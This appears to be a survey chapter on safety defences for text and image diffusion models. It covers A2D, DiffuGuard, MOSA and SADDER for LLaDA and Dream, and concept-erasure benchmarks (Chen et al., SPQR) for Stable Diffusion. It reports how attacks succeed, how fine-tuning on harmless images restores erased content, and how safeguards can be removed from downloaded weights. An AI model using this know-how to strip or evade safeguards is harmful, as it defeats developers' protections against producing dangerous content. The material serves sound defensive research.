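The best-studied diffusion models that write text are LLaDA, introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), and Dream, a similar model from the same year. LLaDA has eight billion parameters and Dream has seven billion, and anyone can download them. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), LLaDA matches LLaMA-3, an ordinary language model of the same size, on 15 standard tasks.

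Text models can cause different harms from image models. They can give someone usable instructions for a crime, so developers train them to refuse such requests.

### How a masked diffusion model writes

A token of text can't be slightly noisy in the way a pixel can, so these models use masks instead. In training, the program picks a masking rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and has the network predict the hidden ones. For a text $x_0$ and its masked version $x_\lambda$, training minimises

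$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log q_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_\lambda)\right]$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct token. Dividing by $\lambda$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating merely because they have more tokens to predict.

To write a reply, the program starts with a fixed number of masked positions after the prompt. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once. The program keeps the most probable predictions and masks the others again, so the network can predict them with more context at the next step. The program normally doesn't change tokens it has kept. Many programs divide a long reply into blocks and finish each block before starting the next.

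### Why a refusal at the start isn't enough

Suppose a developer trains a model not to give away the ending of a detective story, and a user asks who stole the necklace. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so if its first word is "Sorry", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal. Safety training can therefore work mainly by changing the first few words.

A masked diffusion model may be surest of words in the middle. After a few steps, the reply could look like this, with a square for each mask:

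□ □ butler □ □ necklace

"Sorry" no longer fits well at the start, and the most likely completion is "The old butler stole the necklace." Training that only made "Sorry" more likely as the first word has had no effect.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the effect of safety training lasts as a reply is filled in. It compared the token probabilities of safety-trained LLaDA models with those of the base model without safety training, using harmful replies to 150 prompts. The probabilities differed strongly in the first steps, but the difference soon faded, whatever order the positions were filled in.

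Unsafe replies often come close to being refusals. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The model kept such a word in only 4% of these replies, compared with 98% of the safe ones.

They also put a refusal phrase into the reply before the base model began to write. The share of unsafe replies fell from 86% without the phrase to 8% with it at the very start, 35% with it halfway through and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. Text set early in generation therefore affects safety wherever it falls in the reply, but most at the beginning. Correcting only the early steps also gave most of the protection in FLUX's images.

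### What replaces FID and CLIPScore

For text, researchers mostly measure utility with tests with known answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. These are closer to TIFA than to FID, because they check whether specific content is right.

Perplexity measures fluency. A separate language model reads the text and gives each token a probability $p_i$ based on the tokens before it. For $L$ tokens,

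$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 11 means this model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Lower is usually better. Like FID, perplexity doesn't measure whether the output answers the request.

BERTScore compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text, and its scores, like CLIPScore's, fall in a narrow range. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a safeguard raised the perplexity of harmless replies from 17.5 to 943, which suggests near-gibberish, but lowered their BERTScore only from 84.7 to 82.6.

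Researchers also count how often models refuse harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

### A2D: training the model to stop

A2D trains the model to stop writing when the content becomes harmful. It uses the end-of-text token, which already marks where a reply ends and fills the unused positions after it. The program masks random positions in a harmful reply and makes this token the correct answer at each one. In the detective example, the model would learn to put the token in all four squares. For harmless replies and refusals, the correct answers are still the original tokens. Because the masking rate varies, the model is trained to stop at every stage of writing.

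This resembles concept erasure in image models, with the end-of-text token as the anchor and the harmless replies as the retained concepts. The choice of anchor matters here too. When Jeung and colleagues used "the" as the stop signal instead of the end-of-text token, the MMLU score was 55.7 rather than 63.2.

The training data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. The paper's main text gives 30,000 examples, but its appendix gives 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. Processing one example of 320 tokens takes 9.7 trillion operations, a third as many as preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two replies. Ten passes over 3,021 examples should take under an hour on one A100 GPU running at a third of its peak speed. With 30,000 examples, it would take about eight hours.

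The table gives the average success rate of five kinds of attack on 160 harmful requests. The last three columns compare benchmark scores before and after A2D.

| Model | Attack success, original | After preference training | After A2D | General tasks | Mathematics and science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
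| Dream | 40.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

A2D made all three models much safer and lowered their scores by at most about two points on any group of benchmarks. An attack designed for diffusion models succeeded about 83% of the time against the original models and at most 3.5% of the time after A2D. The highest success rate for any attack after A2D was 22%, for another kind of attack on LLaDA-1.5.

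Models trained with A2D refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts. They did less well on 70 long prompts from another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. LLaDA answered 56% of these before A2D and 47% after it. LLaDA-1.5 improved from 46% to 54%, while Dream answered only 14% before and 13% after. With so few prompts, the changes are uncertain, but the results show that a perfect XSTest score doesn't rule out unnecessary refusals. Models trained with A2D refuse by ending their output, so users may not learn why a reply is empty or breaks off.

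The end-of-text token can also save time. These models normally fill every position even when they refuse, so a refusal takes as long as an answer. With A2D, the program can check the first masked position after one step and stop if the end-of-text token has a high enough probability there. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made processing 520 harmful requests six times faster and rejected 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A threshold of 0.8 made it 19.3 times faster but rejected somewhat more harmless prompts. An ordinary service would save little overall, because harmless requests take as long as before. If 1% of requests were harmful, stopping early would save less than 1% of the computation.

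### DiffuGuard: changing which tokens the program keeps

DiffuGuard needs no training. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, argue that keeping only the most probable tokens can discard a refusal that was nearly as likely. Their program therefore adds chance to the selection. For a prediction with probability $p_i$ and a random number $R_i$ between 0 and 1, the score at step $n$ of $N$ is

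$$(1-\alpha_n)\,p_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

Suppose "butler" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.7, and the program will keep only one of them. Without randomness, it always keeps "butler". With $\alpha_n=0.3$, it keeps "Sorry" about 14% of the time. The randomness fades to zero by the last step because it also makes the text less coherent. Choosing entirely at random lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score from 74.7 to 63.9.

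The second part of DiffuGuard checks the first block by comparing the model's activations for the whole prompt with those for the underlying request alone. If they differ too much, DiffuGuard masks part of the block again and fills it with different tokens. This check requires separating the request from the text around it, which may be hard in practice.

Across four models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's abstract gives 14.7%, which is the rate when DiffuGuard is combined with a safety reminder in the prompt. The reminder alone lowered the rate to about 33%, nearly as much as DiffuGuard alone. GSM8K scores fell by 3.0 points on LLaDA and 1.1 on Dream. Li and colleagues report a negligible effect on speed and no significant effect on harmless requests.

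Other groups got worse results with DiffuGuard. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) tested it on three sets of harmful requests. On LLaDA, DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41–50% to 34–41%. On Dream, it raised the rate from about 20% to about 40%.

Yusuf and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on Dream with an attack designed for diffusion models. Attack success fell from 82% to 33% according to one automated judge, but the share of unsafe replies rose slightly, from 81% to 84%, according to another. Perplexity rose from 11 to 537, so the apparent safety may come largely from replies that no longer make sense. With DiffuGuard, the model also refused 64% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 56% without it. A milder version left refusals almost unchanged but gave little protection.

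Like Safe Latent Diffusion, DiffuGuard is easy to remove from a downloaded model.

### MOSA: putting the refusal in the middle

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) proposes Middle-Token Safety Alignment (MOSA), which trains the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of a harmful reply. The refusal ends with an end-of-text token, so a reply that starts with harmful text should soon stop.

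At each training step, the program takes one refusal sentence $s^+$ and one harmful continuation $s^-$. It finds the position $k$ in this window where the model considers each most likely, and calculates the reward

$$R=\max_k\log P_\theta(s^+\text{ at }k)-\max_k\log P_\theta(s^-\text{ at }k)$$

Training increases this reward while a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. The training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs.

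On one set of harmful requests, eight kinds of attack succeeded 73% of the time on average against the original LLaDA and 7% of the time against MOSA. When the same training targeted the first tokens instead of the middle ones, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time, which is good evidence for targeting the middle. However, the eight attacks came from work on left-to-right models, so these results don't show whether MOSA would withstand the attacks designed for diffusion models.

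Xie and colleagues also argue that the middle of a reply matters more for safety than the start, because inserting a fixed phrase there did more harm in their tests. But they used different phrases in the two places, so the wording rather than the position could explain the result. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase in every position and found the strongest effect at the start.

MOSA lowered LLaDA's scores from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K, from 66.4 to 65.9 on MMLU and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval. The main tests didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests, which is an important gap because all the training questions were harmful. GSM8K scores can't be compared between papers, because the unmodified LLaDA scored 69.8 here, 74.7 in DiffuGuard's tests and 54.7 in those by Wang and colleagues.

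### Newer safeguards and newer models

Several methods from 2026 act while the model writes. Wang and colleagues' method keeps an early refusal word once it has remained a strong candidate for three steps in a row. The method needs no training or extra predictions. On plainly worded harmful requests, it reduced unsafe replies from 29% to 23% on LLaDA and from 10% to 5% on Dream, and the GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points.

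Lee and colleagues instead adjust the model's activations and rewrite the first block if a small classifier flags it as unsafe. Their method reduced average attack success on LLaDA to between 23% and 26%, but lowered it by at most 2.5 percentage points on Dream. The method took 19.5% more computation. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose slightly on LLaDA and fell from 33% to 24% on Dream.

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts a method for steering image generation. Let $p$ be the model's prediction for a position, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ an estimate based on several hundred unsafe texts. The corrected prediction is

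$$p+w\,(p-p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

which moves away from the unsafe texts with strength $w$. Yusuf and colleagues' version, SADDER, applies this only at positions where the model's activations are closer to those for harmful replies than to those for safe ones. They tested both on LLaDA's base model with prompts that tend to produce toxic text. "Best of eight" writes eight replies and keeps the one that a scoring model prefers.

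| Method | Unsafe replies | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Predictions per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 19.5 | 256 |

Limiting the correction to risky places protected harmless output, as it did with spatial guidance for images. But it didn't always improve safety. On Dream, the unrestricted version left fewer unsafe replies than SADDER.

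All these tests used LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream or other research models of at most about eight billion parameters. Newer models are larger, and some can revise tokens they have already written. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the design up to 100 billion parameters. LLaDA2.1 can replace a written token if it assigns high confidence to another, according to *Targeted Remasking* (2026). Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, belongs to a family that Yusuf and colleagues describe as having no mask token, so any token can change at any step. A2D's training targets masked positions, so it would have to be redesigned for such a model. A later step could also erase a refusal already written.

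The developers' safety measures for DiffusionGemma include filtering the training data for child sexual abuse material, sensitive personal information and low-quality content, according to NVIDIA's model card, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*. NVIDIA also states that the benchmark tests ran without safety filters, so the published scores don't include any loss of utility that such filters might cause.

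## The methods compared on the same tests

Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same conditions. Their results allow comparisons that can't be made using figures from separate papers, such as whether ten hours of training achieves more than a negative prompt, which needs no training. A second benchmark, SPQR, tests whether a safeguard still works after someone fine-tunes the protected model on harmless pictures.

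### Thirteen methods and one list of harms

Chen and colleagues gave every text-based method the same 14 keywords: four for nudity, five for violence and five for horror. For methods that also need training images, they used 600 made from those keywords. Each protected model then generated 8,015 images from the four sets of risky prompts, and a question-answering classifier counted the unsafe ones.

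The adversarial test used 501 prompts with ten images per prompt. Each model in this test targeted only one kind of harm, so the two columns of removal rates are for different edits. The FID ranges for AdvUnlearn and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also come from single-target versions. SelfD uses safe images to learn a vector for the opposite of the unwanted concept.

| Method | Unsafe images removed | Removed, adversarial prompts | COCO FID | Training time |
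|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), Max | 92% | 96% | 33.4 | none |
| SLD, Strong | 80% | 74% | 27.7 | none |
| Negative prompt | 72% | 34% | 26.3 | none |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 94% | 20.7–25.2 | 605 min |
| SalUn | 64% | 56% | 24.7 | 8 min |
| SLD, Medium | 58% | 32% | 24.0 | none |
| SelfD | 56% | 11% | 30.0 | 6 min |
| MACE | 34% | 85% | 51.2 | 1 min |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 22% | 19.3 | 2 min |
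| UCE | 26% | 46% | 18.9–20.4 | 2 min |
| ESD-x | 8% | 15% | 18.6 | 7 min |
| SPM | 6% | 6% | 19.4 | 153 min |
| ESD-u | 5% | 24% | 17.8 | 7 min |

On ordinary prompts, a negative prompt removed slightly more unsafe content than AdvUnlearn did after ten hours of training. AdvUnlearn did better only under attack. Even then, SLD's Max setting was more robust on nudity, violence and horror in Chen and colleagues' own results, although they call AdvUnlearn the most robust method. But SLD Max produces lower-quality images. Its FID is 14 points worse than SPM's 19.4, which is probably close to the original model's because SPM hardly changes the model.

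Chen and colleagues conclude that no method does well on everything and pick SLD Medium and AdvUnlearn as the most balanced. Neither choice is convincing. SLD Medium removed less unsafe content than a negative prompt did, and its FID was only two points better. Yousaf and colleagues later found that AdvUnlearn lost 13 points on TIFA, although its FID looks acceptable.

Horror was the hardest target. When each method targeted horror alone, SLD Max removed 90% of the horror images on I2P, a negative prompt 74%, AdvUnlearn 45%, UCE 5% and ESD-u 2%. MACE produced more horror images than the original model. Chen and colleagues point out that horror depends more on mood and symbols than on particular objects, which suits methods that use the model's own broad associations with the word.

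More training images sometimes help the methods that use them. SalUn removed 25% of the nudity on I2P with 20 images, 81% with 200, and 97% with 1,000, though going from 200 to 1,000 raised FID from 18.1 to 23.7. MACE and Concept Ablation did not improve with more images.

The choice of keyword can matter as much and takes no computation. As a negative prompt, "nudity" removed 80% of the unsafe images from prompts about sex, but "sex" removed only 15% of the unsafe images from prompts about nudity. These figures are rough because the tests used about 20 prompts per keyword. On I2P, "nudity" alone removed 82% of the nudity, compared with 83% for all four nudity keywords together.

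### Why ESD and MACE fail with a long list

Several methods did far better when nudity was the only target. The table compares the two tasks on I2P. The second task uses either the four nudity keywords or 200 images.

| Method | All three harms removed | FID | Nudity removed, sole target | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, Max | 92% | 33.4 | 97% | 23.4 |
| Negative prompt | 74% | 26.3 | 83% | 20.4 |
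| AdvUnlearn | 71% | – | 72% | 20.7 |
| SalUn | 62% | 24.7 | 81% | 18.1 |
| MACE | 33% | 51.2 | 65% | 21.2 |
| UCE | 23% | – | 65% | 18.9 |
| ESD-u | 6% | 17.8 | 64% | 15.3 |

With just the word "nudity", ESD-u removed 72%. Part of its collapse with the full list comes from what the test counts. Even as a sole target, violence fell by only 18% and horror by 2%, and horror is the most common of the three harms. Human labels found nudity in 15.5% of the original model's I2P images, violence in 10.1% and horror in 20.7%. If one model could combine the three separate edits without any loss, it would remove about

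$$\frac{15.5\times 64\%+10.1\times 18\%+20.7\times 2\%}{15.5+10.1+20.7}\approx 26\%$$

This is a rough estimate, since some images show more than one harm. It suggests that the mix of harms accounts for the fall from 64% to 26%, and that erasing everything at once accounts for the further fall to 6%.

One likely cause is that the directions for different harms interfere with each other. ESD trains the model to move away from the direction its prompt gives, and a prompt of 14 unrelated words may give a mixed direction that matches none of them well. Xiang and colleagues found the same kind of interference in steering methods.

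Chen and colleagues instead blame ESD's settings, which need tuning for each concept. Both explanations could be right, but ESD's loss can't be the whole problem because AdvUnlearn uses it too. By the same calculation, AdvUnlearn should remove 65%, and it removed 71%. AdvUnlearn's repeated search for prompts that bring back the removed content may uncover harms that the mixed direction misses.

MACE failed differently, by damaging ordinary pictures. Its CLIPScore fell to 16.4 when it erased the full list of 14 keywords, while its versions with a single target scored 23 to 24. Those keywords can be harder to erase than the 100 celebrities MACE is reported to erase, because a word like "disturbing" covers far more of what a model draws than one person's face does.

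### SPQR: testing again after harmless fine-tuning

People who download an image model often fine-tune it to learn a style, a product or a language. SPQR, revised in 2026, tests what this does to 11 safeguards. Its main test trains the whole denoiser on about 5,000 harmless COCO pictures and captions. Each method gets four scores between 0 and 1, for safety ($S$), faithfulness to prompts ($P$), image quality ($Q$) and robustness to the fine-tuning ($R$). The overall score is their harmonic mean. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

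| Method | Safety | Prompts | Quality | Robustness | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 |

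For RECE, the calculation is

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.938}+\frac{1}{0.973}+\frac{1}{0.934}+\frac{1}{0.980}}=0.956$$

This confirms the table, so the 0.608 reported for RECE elsewhere in the paper must be a mistake or left over from an earlier version.

The ranking for robustness to harmless fine-tuning is nearly the reverse of the one for adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train against attacks, are among the least robust to this fine-tuning. A plausible reason for AdvUnlearn's result is that it changes only the text encoder, and a denoiser that trains on ordinary captions with that encoder can learn to interpret the altered vectors.

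However, the robustness scores have a serious problem. The formula in the paper is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h/\tau}},\qquad \tau=1$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in harm after fine-tuning. If harm stays the same, $\Delta h$ is zero and $R$ is 0.5, so a perfectly stable safeguard gets half marks. To score 0.980, harm must fall by 3.9. In percentage points, RECE's model would have to become considerably safer by training on photographs of kitchens and buses. AdvUnlearn's 0.159 would mean a rise of only 1.7 points, which is hardly a collapse.

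SalUn's score is impossible under this formula. Its safety score of 0.998 implies that about 0.2% of its images were harmful at the start. Harm could therefore fall by at most 0.2 points, which gives

$$R\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}}=0.55$$

Yet its robustness score is 0.726 in the main test and 1.000 in a lighter one. The benchmark must have used some other formula or scale, but it doesn't include the harm rates needed to check this. The ranking of the methods may still be informative if higher scores consistently mean less added harm. But the score measures only how much the harm rate changes, so a model that stays at 7% can score higher than one that rises from 0.2% to 3%.

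Subject to that caution, UCE also scored higher than ESD on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi weakened most safeguards more than fine-tuning on English captions did. ESD's robustness fell to 0.291 and RECE's to 0.740. FID improved for all 11 methods and CLIPScore didn't fall for any, so a developer who checked only those two metrics would think the fine-tuning had gone well.

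SPQR's quality score of 0.907 for MACE also seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' FID of 51.2. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks tested different edits. Chen and colleagues' figure comes from the model damaged by the full list of targets, while their single-target versions had normal FIDs of 17 to 22. In SPQR, fine-tuning improved MACE's FID by less than one point, which suggests there was little damage to repair.

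SPQR's scale also makes differences in FID look small, because it scores each method relative to the best and worst tested. The worst, EraseDiff, must have started with an FID above 217, since its FID fell by 217 points during fine-tuning. On a scale that wide, a model 33 points worse than the best would still score about 0.8. Both studies did find that MACE follows prompts less well than UCE or ESD.

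### How harmless pictures bring the content back

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images could restore erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) published the raw rates that SPQR lacks. They fine-tuned protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three collections of cartoon images, after checking by hand that none showed overt nudity. They then counted how many images with exposed body parts each model produced from risky prompts.

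Kim and colleagues tested two erasure methods, ESD and the more aggressive SDD. Each safeguard either changed the whole denoiser or was an adapter. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over the three collections.

| Safeguard | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the safeguard detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 50.8% | – |
| ESD, whole denoiser | 11.5% | 27.4% | – |
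| ESD, adapter | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, whole denoiser | 4.3% | 24.8% | – |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the rate in every case, though all the protected models remained safer than the unprotected one. Fine-tuning on Danbooru, a collection of user drawings on the border between safe and unsafe, did the most damage, raising the rate for ESD from 11.5% to 40.0%. Fine-tuning on just five photographs of a pair of sneakers also weakened a safeguard.

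The unsafe images returned early in training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues think the weights first move back towards their original state, because undoing the safety edit is an easy way to reduce the training loss. To test this, they subtracted the cartoon-style adapter from the original model. The resulting model produced less nudity even when prompted for it, so the adapter must have learned something close to the reverse of the safety edit.

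The type of fine-tuning matters too, because a safeguard trained as an adapter starts out safer but is easier for another adapter to cancel. When ESD had changed the whole denoiser and the later training used only an adapter, the share of images that a classifier judged unsafe stayed at about 9%. This fits with SPQR, where training an adapter did little harm to ESD. When both were adapters, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

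### Three ways to keep the safeguard

The detached column in the table shows Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix and $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the safety adapter, the developer removes the safety adapter, trains the new adapter $\Delta W_{\text{new}}$ on $W_0$ alone, and then adds both:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

The new adapter is trained separately from the safety edit, so its training does not push it to reverse that edit. The method requires no extra training, and adding both adapters to the weights leaves generation time unchanged. The model learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The safety adapter raised COCO FID from 16.5 to 18.0, the same as ESD applied to the whole denoiser.

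The remedy worked less well on a broader set of harmful prompts, where the share of inappropriate images rose from 41% to 49%, though ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 67%. The remedy also requires whoever does the fine-tuning to detach the adapter before training and reattach it afterwards. A company that lets customers train models on its servers can do this for them, but the developer of an open model would have to publish the unprotected weights and trust users to put the adapter back.

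ResAlign tries to make the edit itself survive, so that users don't have to cooperate. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. During safety training, the program estimates where later fine-tuning would take the weights and reduces the harm at that point as well. Simulating every fine-tuning step and tracing its effects back would take a great deal of memory. ResAlign instead treats fine-tuning as a single optimisation problem that starts from the protected weights $\theta$ and stays near them:

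$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\;L_{\text{new}}(\vartheta)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert\vartheta-\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the loss on the user's new data. The second penalises distance from the protected weights, and a larger $\rho$ allows more change. The minimum value of this expression is called a Moreau envelope. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how $\theta'$ moves when $\theta$ changes:

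$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\theta}=(I+\rho H)^{-1}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L_{\text{new}}$. The program can therefore estimate how to adjust $\theta$ so that $\theta'$ is safe, without retracing the fine-tuning step by step. It repeats this with many kinds of simulated fine-tuning, so that the edit doesn't suit only one. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign stayed safer than earlier methods across a wide range of data and training set-ups, while preserving harmless generation.

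The third approach places the edit where fine-tuning is less likely to undo it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They fine-tuned the original model in three common ways and looked for heads whose outputs kept the same strength and main directions. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions before and after, the similarity is

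$$\frac{\lVert U_0^\top U\rVert_F^2}{r}$$

which is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. In models that had undergone erasure and then fine-tuning, the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to their original behaviour than other heads did. An edit stored in those heads is therefore likely to fade. Their method, SHACE, freezes these heads during erasure so that the other weights have to absorb the change.

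Li, Xiong and colleagues object that ResAlign depends on the kinds of fine-tuning it simulates and may not handle others. SHACE has the same limitation because it uses three kinds of fine-tuning to choose its heads. It also assumes that later training is unrelated to the erased concept, so it offers no guarantee against someone who tries to restore that concept.

A simpler option is to apply the safeguard again after fine-tuning. In a small SPQR test, this restored 86% of RECE's original safety and 81% of ESD's. Reapplying RECE takes only seconds.

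### When a one-off edit becomes cheaper

Calculated the same way, the break-even point against SLD is about 35,000 images for AdvUnlearn, almost 9,000 for SPM, about 380 for ESD and about 125 for UCE. Even a hobbyist may generate enough images in a weekend to pass the break-even points for ESD and UCE.

Edits have an even greater advantage over newer steering methods. Differential Vector Erasure adds about 11 seconds to each FLUX image, so an hour of training would save time overall after about 330 images. If a video takes five minutes to generate and a safeguard doubles that, four hours of training would save time overall after 48 videos.

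A developer has to repeat the preparation for every model that needs its own edit. For 20 customised models, this would take about 200 hours with AdvUnlearn but less than an hour with UCE. Reusing one retrained encoder would avoid most of those 200 hours, though AdvUnlearn's encoder protected some customised models much less well.

A negative prompt needs no preparation and usually adds no time, so an edit can rarely beat it on computing time. An edit is then worth making only if it produces better pictures, resists attacks better or is harder to remove.

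### Comparing the different approaches

The next table lists methods from image, video and text generation. The figures come from different tests and models, so small differences between rows mean nothing. "Removed" is the reduction in unsafe output.

| Method | Cost | Ordinary risky requests | Under attack | Harmless requests | How to undo it with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | almost none | at most 38% removed | – | some false alarms | delete one line of code |
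| SPOT | two extra 7-billion-parameter models | 83–96% removed | at most 6% of images inappropriate | 98% of captions unchanged | skip the rewriting |
| Negative prompt | usually none | 72% removed | 34% removed | FID 26.3 | change a setting |
| SLD, Max | 40% more time per image | 92% removed | 96% removed | FID 33.4 | delete the sampling rule |
| RECE | seconds of preparation | 94% of sexual body parts removed | 13% to about 65% of attacks succeed | CLIPScore down 0.4 | train further |
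| AdvUnlearn | ten hours of preparation | 71% removed | 94% removed | TIFA down 13 | restore the old encoder |
| SAGE | minutes of preparation | – | about 1% of attacks succeed | TIFA down 1 | restore the old encoder |
| Differential Vector Erasure (FLUX) | three times the time per image | 76% of body parts removed | 5–17% of attacks succeed | GenEval down 8 on Z-Image | delete the sampling rule |
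| OPSD-Erase (Z-Image) | training on newly generated images | 90% of nude images removed | up to 3% of images nude | GenEval down 2 | train further |
| T2VUnlearning (video) | 2–4 hours per concept | 84% of nude frames removed | 21% of frames nude | object score down 2 | remove the adapters |
| A2D (LLaDA, text) | one to eight hours, estimated | – | 7% of attacks succeed | scores down by at most 1 | train further |

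SPOT and SAGE have the best combination of safety and utility for Stable Diffusion, but the figures for both come from their own developers. Neither method was among the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested or the 11 in SPQR. SAGE's safety may also weaken after harmless fine-tuning, and its own tests wouldn't show this. Like AdvUnlearn, it changes only the text encoder, and AdvUnlearn had one of the lowest robustness scores after such fine-tuning.

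The last column also makes edited weights look more secure than they are, because many people who download a model train it further for their own purposes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training a model to draw cartoon characters undid much of the safeguard, so users could weaken it without knowing it was there.
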